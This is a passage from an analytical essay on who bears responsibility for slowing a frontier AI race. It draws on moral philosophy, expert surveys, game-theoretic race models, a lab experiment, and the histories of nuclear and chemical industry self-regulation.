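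The usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, is to identify who did the wrong. Factory owners who cheat or beat their workers are guilty on this model, and Young does not excuse them. But the model leaves out the pressure on those owners, which comes from thousands of firms and shoppers who follow accepted rules and intend no harm. Young calls the result structural injustice. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility concerns the future and does not imply guilt.

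Sharing a responsibility doesn't mean having an equal part in it. Young's later book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) gives four measures by which people can judge what to do:

- *Power* is the ability to influence the process. A large retailer can change its suppliers' conditions more easily than a shopper can.
- *Privilege* is the benefit an agent gets from the process. Those who gain most can usually change their habits without serious hardship.
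- *Interest* is the stake an agent has in change. Garment workers have the strongest interest in better conditions, so they too have a part to play, though they are the victims.
- *Collective ability* is the capacity to act through a group that already exists, such as a union, a university or an association of shareholders.

In AI, the actors with power include the leading developers, governments, and the companies that supply chips and computing. Those with privilege also include investors and highly paid staff. Those with an interest include the public, as well as insurers and businesses that would suffer if a model they depend on failed. Legislatures, unions and industry bodies have more collective ability because they can already make decisions as groups.

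Critics doubt that responsibility comes from taking part in a process. Someone who has nothing to do with child prostitution but could help end it surely has a reason to do so, and a country with no AI industry may likewise have a responsibility to support a treaty. Some people who do take part in an unjust system are too poor or vulnerable to owe much. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that people who neglect a responsibility for long enough do become blameworthy.

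That objection is especially strong in the case of a frontier developer. Young designed her social connection model for cases in which nobody can trace an effect to one participant, but anyone can see which company released an AI system and often what it did to influence the law. The liability model fits such a company fairly well, while the social connection model is more useful for participants less directly involved, such as a pension fund that owns shares in several AI companies.

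### Whether a set of rivals can have a duty

Lawford-Smith's objection to giving obligations to uncoordinated groups still stands in the way of saying that rival developers have a duty together.

Stephanie Collins, a philosopher who works on groups, accepts the objection and goes round it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some outcome is morally urgent, and no existing agent can or will secure it alone.
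2. The people who could secure it together have no way of deciding as a group, so the group has no duty.
3. If enough of them took steps towards organising, they would form a body that could secure it.
4. Each of them can take such steps at a reasonable cost.
5. So each has a duty to take them, while responding to what the others do. Collins calls this a collectivization duty.
6. Once the body exists, it has a duty to secure the outcome and to give its members tasks, and they have duties to carry out those tasks.

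A company can make decisions, so it can hold a collectivization duty as a person can. For rival developers, the duty begins with modest acts, such as proposing talks, stating the terms on which they would slow down, or paying for a body that could inspect them all. Antitrust law may limit what they can agree to. If a government could already impose the necessary rule, the companies' duty may be to press it to do so rather than to build a new organisation.

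Felix Pinkert and Anne Schwenkenbecher reject the second step. They think several agents can hold a duty jointly without first becoming an organisation. Suppose two strangers find a cyclist trapped under a tree that neither can lift alone. It is natural to say that *they* ought to lift it, even though they have no procedure for making decisions. Schwenkenbecher limits such duties to agents who are capable of acting together, and has denied that everyone on earth can jointly hold a duty to stop climate change.

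Frontier developers resemble the two strangers more than they resemble humanity, because their leaders can talk to each other. Pinkert holds that agents' ability to get into a position to act together can be enough to give them a joint duty. On these views, the developers may already have a joint duty to make their industry safe, which they breach together if they keep racing.

The two views differ in practice when every company makes an offer and nothing comes of it. On Collins's view, each company may have done what it owed, at least if its offer was serious and it kept responding to the others. On the joint view, the companies still have a shared duty to meet, and all of them must keep looking for a way to meet it.

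Pinkert also considers the case in which each company is right that its own restraint would change nothing. He argues that agents must choose the best act given what others are doing and must also be willing to do their part if the others do theirs. Two developers that each race only because the other does might meet the first requirement, but they fail the second if neither would stop when the other stopped. Outsiders cannot observe that willingness directly, though a public promise with stated conditions is some evidence of it.

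### What makes the duty fall on one agent rather than another

Even if all developers have some duty, their duties may differ. The climate debate offers three main principles for deciding who should bear the costs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats each as incomplete. "The polluter pays" fits the ordinary idea that people should answer for what they do, but some polluters are dead and others could not have known about the harm. "The beneficiary pays" covers people who benefited from pollution they did not cause, but some of them are still very poor. "Those who can, pay" avoids burdening the poor, but takes no account of who created the problem.

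A fourth ground is official role, since a government has a duty to protect its public whether or not it caused the danger. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced AI. This raises a related difficulty, because people first thought that the duty to uphold human rights fell mainly on states, and extending it to technologists requires an argument. A fifth ground is being first in the field, which Bradley and Saad relied on when they assigned the leading company a special burden.

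Applied to six agents, these grounds give roughly the following result:

| Agent | Causing the problem | Capacity | Benefit | Official role | First in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Strong: sets the pace and adds its own risk | Strong: can slow down and may keep its place | Strong: revenue, staff and influence | Weak: mainly its own promises | Strong |
| Trailing developer | Moderate: adds risk and keeps up the pressure | Moderate: can propose or accept terms | Moderate | Weak: mainly its own promises | None |
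| Government | Varies: strong if it funds or urges a race | Strong at home, weaker abroad | Moderate: taxes, economic and military advantage | Strong: must protect the public | Strong if it hosts the leading developers |
| Regulator | Weak, unless it neglects its powers | Moderate: depends on its powers and staff | None | Strong within its mandate | Moderate: others may copy its rules |
| Investor | Moderate: pays for the race | Moderate: greater for large holders | Strong: expects the profits | Weak: answers mainly to its own clients | Moderate for a company's main backer |
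| Employee | Weak or moderate, depending on the job | Weak alone, moderate in a group | Moderate: pay and shares | Weak, except for safety staff | Weak |

The leading developer and the government that hosts it have strong duties on most of the grounds, so disputing one ground would not release either of them. The developer can make the first offer and accept the first losses, while the government can legally bind companies that would refuse any offer. A trailing developer can reasonably expect the leader to move first, but the leader's offer will fail if no trailing developer accepts it. The grounds differ most in what they imply for investors, who gain a great deal but have little official responsibility for public safety. Individual employees have little influence, but they can increase it by acting together, as staff at AI companies did in a 2026 letter.

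One agent can have a duty to act while another pays. In climate policy, a developing country might have a duty to adopt clean technology while richer countries cover the cost. Similarly, a government could require a small developer to install expensive security but pay part of the cost itself if the company could not otherwise survive.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how people who study AI risk assign these duties. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons before revising their own. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated up to 24 risks within their own areas of knowledge. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race for advantage and so become more likely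 to release unsafe systems.

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that they would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 7 per cent chance if companies and governments took practical and cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm included financial losses of over $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so these estimates also cover outcomes without mass death.

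The estimate for competition fell by more than half, while those for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks started higher and fell by less than half, to 12 per cent each. The experts may therefore have thought racing was one of the easier dangers to reduce, though Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot tell why the estimates fell, and each expert may have imagined different precautions. One expert wrote that there are "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", and suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurance company through which they would police each other. The same expert was less confident about rivalry between countries.

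The experts gave the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. The general public mostly received 2 or 3, though the experts thought it among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that giving responsibility to people without power risks "misplacing accountability", which is a reason to be careful with Young's measure of interest.

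The study defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. A high score for governments could mean that they ought to act, that they are able to, or that they helped to cause the problem. The panel was also not a neutral sample, since it consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Its ratings are better evidence of what informed people expect of developers and governments than of what either is morally obliged to do.

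Saeri and colleagues also point out that the two groups with the most responsibility may fail together. Developers under pressure to race have a reason to lobby for weaker rules, and weaker rules increase the pressure. One expert thought that companies that undermine regulation should bear far more responsibility for the outcome, which is consistent with the negative second-order duty.

### How much each owes when others refuse

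Cripps limits the promotional duty to what people can do without unreasonable sacrifice. If the duty rests on beneficence, she suggests that it doesn't require anyone to accept a serious interference with a central human interest, such as a broken leg or weeks away from their young children. If it rests on the duty not to cause harm, it may require much greater sacrifices, though philosophers dispute this when the harm comes from many people's separate actions.

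A frontier developer makes the dangerous product itself, so the higher limit suits it better. It is also hard to say what a company's central human interests would be. Lower profits may disappoint shareholders without depriving them of anything they need. An employee who loses a job or a work visa by speaking out may suffer much more, so a company can owe sacrifices that its staff do not. Similarly, Caney would expect different things from countries depending on whether they have more or less than their fair share.

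The harder problem is what the willing owe when others refuse. Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and four developers could each pay $25 million, but two of them decline. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that it is unfair to demand more of people than they would owe if everyone complied. On that view the other two still owe $25 million each, and the project gets half its money. Cripps follows Anja Karnein, who argues that other people's refusal can change what a person has to do but not the most that morality can demand of them. The willing should then take up the slack until they reach that limit. If the project costs T, m developers are willing and the limit for each is L, each owes

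c = min(L, T / m)

If the limit were $40 million each, the two would pay $80 million in total and the project would be $20 million short. Karnein's view seems better here, because the public needs protection whether or not the burden is fair. The developers who paid extra have a complaint against those who refused, but not against the public.

This calculation works for things that one company can do in another's place, such as publishing safety research, paying for inspectors or drafting a standard. It does not work for restraint, because a developer cannot make a rival's model safe by testing its own twice, and a longer delay may achieve less if the rival uses the time to take the lead. The rival's refusal therefore changes what the careful developer owes. It may owe less waiting than it would under an agreement and more effort to get the others to join one, but it still may not release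 a dangerous model.

Caney observes that when some people fail to do their share, either others do more or the people whom the duty protects get less protection. One of his six possible responses to non-compliance is to settle for a less ambitious target, such as one that allows more warming. A developer that accepts a higher risk because its rivals will not wait has chosen that response, and the public bears the added risk. Another response is to change the incentives so that fewer people refuse to do their share in future. A developer can attempt this while also doing some of what others have left undone.

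Taking up slack is also a poor permanent arrangement. Cripps thinks willing people must eventually persuade the unwilling to join, or find a way to make them carry a fair share. Developers can try to persuade their rivals, but only a government can lawfully compel a rival that still refuses.

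## What models and experiments say about changing an AI race

A government can make developers be careful by changing what they gain from racing. A game with invented numbers shows how large the change has to be. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or fast. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
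| **A is fast** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 3 by being fast and 2 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, which makes being fast A's dominant choice. B is in the same position, so both are fast and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful.

If the government fines any fast developer an amount p, being fast is worth 8 − p against a careful rival and 3 − p against a fast one.

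- If p is below 1, being fast is still dominant.
- If p is between 1 and 2, each developer prefers to be fast if the other is careful, and careful if the other is fast. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.
- If p is above 2, being careful is dominant. Both developers get 6 and neither pays a fine.

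A weak fine can leave a careful developer worse off than no fine. If the fine p is 1.5, one developer may race and get 6.5 while the other holds back and gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get without a fine. A company can therefore have good reason to oppose a weak rule and support a strong one. The fine needed to deter racing also grows with the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 41 instead of 8, the fine would have to exceed 35.

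### Who pays for the rule

Somebody has to persuade a legislature to pass such a rule. Suppose that A can spend an amount c on this, for instance by publishing evidence or lobbying, and that its effort raises the chance of a fine above 2 by q. The rule would give A 6 instead of 3, so the effort pays for A if

3q > c

B would gain just as much without spending anything. For the two developers together, the effort pays if

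6q > c

If c is 0.3, A benefits only if its effort raises the chance of the rule by more than 10 percentage points, while the pair benefits from any increase above 5. If the increase is 7 points, A would give up 0.3 to gain 0.21, and B would gain 0.21 without doing anything. Together they would be 0.12 better off, but A would be 0.09 worse off, so it has no self-interested reason to act. B faces the same choice, so neither supports the rule even though both want it.

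Like the race itself, making the rule is thus a collective action problem. More developers make it worse, because each developer's own threshold stays at 10 points while the joint threshold keeps falling. But acting alone requires a much smaller sacrifice in lobbying than in the race. A gives up only 0.09 if it lobbies alone, compared with 1 if it is careful while B is fast. This supports Silver and Garofalo's view that lobbying is rarely burdensome enough to excuse a company from trying.

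The table also leaves out the benefit to the public. If the rule were worth 30 to everybody else, the effort would be worthwhile for society once it raised the chance of the rule by 0.3/36, or less than 1 percentage point. Between that threshold and 10 percentage points, a duty to change conditions would therefore require effort that self-interest does not justify. Above 10 points, the effort is in the developer's own interest, so its burden is no excuse for doing nothing.

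The calculation treats the developers as equals. A developer that expects to win the race has an expected payoff above 3 from racing, so it gains less from a rule and may even lose.

### Conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make rivals more likely to cooperate. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table:

- *Shared upside* is a large gain when everyone is careful, which raises the 6.
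- *Low advantage* means that a company gains little by racing against a careful rival, which lowers the 8.
- *Low exposure* means that a company loses little by being careful alone, which raises the 2.
- *Shared downside* is a heavy loss when everyone races, which lowers the 3.

The fifth, *high trust*, concerns what each company expects of the others. Trust doesn't help in the original game, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but it would decide the outcome if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 8. If both racing were worth 1 to each developer instead of 3, the game would become chicken, so making both developers more afraid of a race is not enough to make both careful.

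Askell and colleagues also proposed four strategies. Companies and others could correct harmful misconceptions about AI development and collaborate on shared research and engineering problems. They could also open more of their work to oversight, which mainly builds trust, and reward those who keep to ethical and safety standards, which changes the payoffs.

Researchers disagree about whether governments would slow AI development if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence between the United States and its rivals is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint to winning. They reason that the assumptions that might motivate a country to race also imply a high risk of war and of losing control of the technology. A mathematical model from RAND, however, suggests that states' incentives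 will continue to favour acceleration. A treaty might need only reliable verification if Katzke and Futerman are right, but it would also need penalties or rewards if the RAND model is right.

### The number of rivals

One of the oldest formal models of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for the enmity between teams. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

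1 − μ / (en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk and five teams an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

The model therefore implies that mergers usually make the race safer, as does anything that makes losing less bad for a team. Extra teams make it safer, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

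*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Firms believe that coming first is enormously valuable. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

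In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing towards an outcome that they expect to be bad for them only when the number is above that level. The effect of controls on computing power and other resources also depends on this cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the addition on safety, but it increases the danger when there are many.

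Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors discuss mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public project that competes with the private ones. None of these remedies helps in every market. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, since common rules relieve the pressure to keep up. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence of its goodwill, though the support is still useful.

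An earlier paper by the third co-author, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reached nearly the opposite result about the number of developers. It assumes that loosening restrictions on a technology makes a developer's product more competitive, but that loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe. The overall risk depends only on the least restricted product, so a developer that is more careful than the others becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction, and the preferences of the most reckless developer determine how safe that level can be.

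A single developer would be more careful than two. But two developers can be worse than three or four, because with more rivals, relaxing safety slightly is less likely to change who wins. In Polborn's model, two is the worst number whenever the most reckless developer cares less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe.

The difference comes from how each model produces danger. A third developer adds no risk in Polborn's model if it is only as lax about safety as the other two, but it does add risk if it brings a dangerous system of its own or splits the industry's resources further. Frontier developers train separate systems, each of which can fail in its own way, so the 2026 model is probably closer to their situation. But because the models disagree, mergers are a risky remedy. Going from five developers to two might not help, and a monopoly could abuse its power in ways unrelated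 to racing.

### One careful company or a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a careful developer achieves by slowing down alone. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

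Delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. Under a common rule, the industry should accept the extra month if V is at least r, the monthly rate at which it discounts future profits. A developer in a race of N accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The term Nr appears because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The other term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. With Gan's numbers, the industry as a whole would wait for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, while a racing developer requires about 8.3 per cent.

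The effect on the outcome is large:

| Three developers | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
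| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would use half their computing power for research. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ gives that result. The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages. For example, a perfect liability rule would make each developer take into account all the danger it adds, but in this model it would help less than removing the reward for speed.

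The common rule in the table maximizes the developers' joint payoff. Gan did not include losses to anyone else. The three would therefore want such a rule even if they cared only about their own profits, as A and B do in the simple game, but they would still break a voluntary promise to follow it.

Requiring more safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe less than limiting speed would. If every developer had to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Developers would cancel part of the benefit by racing harder. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

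How much good a developer does by slowing down alone depends on how its rivals react. In the 2026 Chicago model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving developer keeps, and speed up if it is smaller. With his own numbers, a small act of restraint doesn't change their pace, and a large one slows them only partly. A developer that holds back alone therefore does some good, but much less than it would by helping to establish a rule for everyone. This further supports Cripps's view that promoting cooperation generally takes priority over imitating it.

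### Danger, shared profits and secrecy

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that greater danger will not necessarily stop companies from racing. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, that each company would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whoever builds the system. A company expects 10 − 100 = −90 if it builds first and −100 if its rival does. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the figures would be −990 and −1,000. Building first would still be better by 10, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way.

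The case for liability is that it would make a company pay more for a disaster it caused than for one a rival caused, so the loss would not cancel out. But a court can collect only what a company owns, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody to sue. Liability therefore works best when it applies to smaller harms or to risky conduct before any harm occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about the effects of fear. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Firms that are pacing move forward together as safety improves. If one gets ahead, it pauses at some point until safety or its rival catches up.

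Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing.

Shared danger restrains these firms because the leader can lower the risk by stopping, and its rival, which also wants to survive, has a reason not to rush past it. In the preemption example, stopping doesn't lower the risk because the rival takes the same risk instead. Frontier developers resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms to the extent that they can see and respond to each other's moves. When a firm can hide its progress, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This is a reason for companies to disclose what their internal models can do.

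Armstrong and colleagues had found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their example with two teams, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams learn each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close takes fewer safety precautions. But their teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Real companies release one model after another, so the newer result is a better guide to how they would behave, although publishing a close ranking of rivals could still make them race harder. The most useful disclosures would be about what companies are doing, such as whether one is training a much larger model.

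Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. No developer could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some research, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

Sharing the profits is another way to make losing less frightening. A windfall clause is a promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it lowers enmity because a losing team receives part of the winner's gain. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous technology. The bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the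 rewards of leadership are high it works only for some sizes of gap between the two, so a leader that waits may miss its chance to offer it.

### How people behave in a race

Economic models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played an AI race game. The game builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han and others, 2019), in which developers who skip safety procedures move faster but risk a personal setback.

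Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, and their main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose "safe" or "unsafe" in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned more that round. After five rounds, every further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the company in front won a prize worth £2 but could lose all its earnings from the game. The chance of losing them was the share of its choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

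| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

A player in the 90 per cent group who always chose "unsafe" and won had only a 1 in 10 chance of keeping the money. Yet players in that group chose "unsafe" more than half the time, about as often as those who faced a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that these two groups would differ and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its players did take more risks than the others.

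The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. In one analysis, the odds of choosing "unsafe" were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind seemed more inclined to take risks, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis, not significant in another, and slightly reversed in a simpler one. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

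The experiment gives some support to transparency and conditional promises, since players were more likely to show restraint when they saw it in others. It also suggests that raising an already severe personal penalty may change little, though a legal department would probably weigh such a penalty more carefully than someone playing for £2. Because the risk fell only on the player who took it, the study doesn't show whether people would have been more careful if their choices had endangered others.

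Researchers have also used language models as players in races of this kind. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the models differed in how they responded to risk and to opponents, and adding players did not consistently make them more or less safe. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and rewording the same situation could change how they played. Using language models to simulate companies is therefore a poor substitute for evidence about real ones.

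### Whether competition can reward safety

Competition can also make companies safer. In the simple game, a bonus above 2 for being careful has the same effect as a fine above 2 for being fast, and customers could provide that bonus. According to Askell and colleagues, buyers in ordinary markets who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it, and a company that sells dangerous goods risks a damaged reputation, lawsuits and stricter regulation.

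Most of the race models leave out customers. Gan excludes revenue from them, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* compete for a single prize, and the experiment had no customers at all. Many of these races also have an end point, but Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to trade safety for speed. A company that expects to keep selling for decades also has a reputation to protect. The models therefore likely exaggerate the pressure to sacrifice safety on companies whose customers care about safety and can judge it.

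But customers reward only some kinds of safety. A bank may refuse to buy a model that leaks its data, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Askell and colleagues compare this to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. Buyers also have trouble judging how safe a complex AI system is. Independent testing would help them judge, and liability for harm to outsiders would give companies a reason to prevent it.

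A safety restriction can be a selling point at first and lose its appeal over time. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who deal with each other through AI agents. Some choose an agent that can only cooperate, and others keep one that can cheat. The restricted agent is initially attractive because others can see that its user will keep a bargain. But selfish people exploit those users and do better than them, so cooperative people gradually become rarer, until nobody wants the restricted agent.

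The decline is avoidable if people can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is unrestricted. Ao and Wu show that everyone, including selfish people, may then choose restricted agents. The Montreal Protocol's import bans worked in a similar way. Large buyers of AI, such as governments and banks, could do the same by buying only from developers that accept inspection.

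## How nuclear operators and chemical firms tried to regulate themselves

Companies can also inspect each other without waiting for customers or a law to demand it. Two American industries tried this, each after an accident at one company damaged the reputation of all the others. Nuclear operators created a body that once helped remove a utility's top executives, while chemical manufacturers created a programme that relied on its members to grade themselves for more than ten years.

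### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and told the industry to also set and police its own. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked.

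The United States then had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, and INPO inspected every site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and discuss their findings. The utilities paid for the inspections according to how many reactors they owned. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it had the expertise that government inspectors often lack.

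INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them all the grades. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant closing the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected what a utility paid for insurance. Plant owners insured their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charged well-run sites less. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to prove to NEIL that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

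Harm to the public falls under a separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It limits what the industry owes after an accident, but since the 1970s it has required all operators to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", and that their operators realized this only after Three Mile Island.

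INPO could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. Letters and further visits achieved little until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

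### Why it worked, and how well

The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees found that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they united against what he called "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities", because another accident anywhere could have shut them all down. He called the result communitarian regulation, in which the utilities came to share a sense of how a responsible operator behaves and held each other to it.

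Rees did not think peer pressure had done this alone. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, list three conditions he considered important: there were few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish anyone who cheated.

Frontier developers are even fewer, but they compete much harder. A utility with its own territory and regulated prices lost nothing by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown, whereas an AI developer that shares a method of controlling its models may help a rival sell a better product. Competition does not always make safety worse, however. About half of American reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers, and *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. A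 likely reason is that an unreliable plant loses money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some AI failures also cost the developer money, such as when a model crashes a customer's systems. But if someone steals a model and uses it to attack a third party, the developer may lose very little.

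The record since 1979 is good. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. It is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused, because federal regulation also changed after the accident and every utility joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that when nearly all firms in an industry join a programme at once, researchers have no comparison group.

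Another limitation is secrecy, since INPO shows its grades to executives but not to the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial, and has criticised some inspections by both INPO and the NRC as too lenient.

The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early for the company to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee small reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, which its chair justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right that this culture partly depends on the regulator, the NRC could weaken it by relying on it too much.

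### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1989. Its members had reason to worry, because the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

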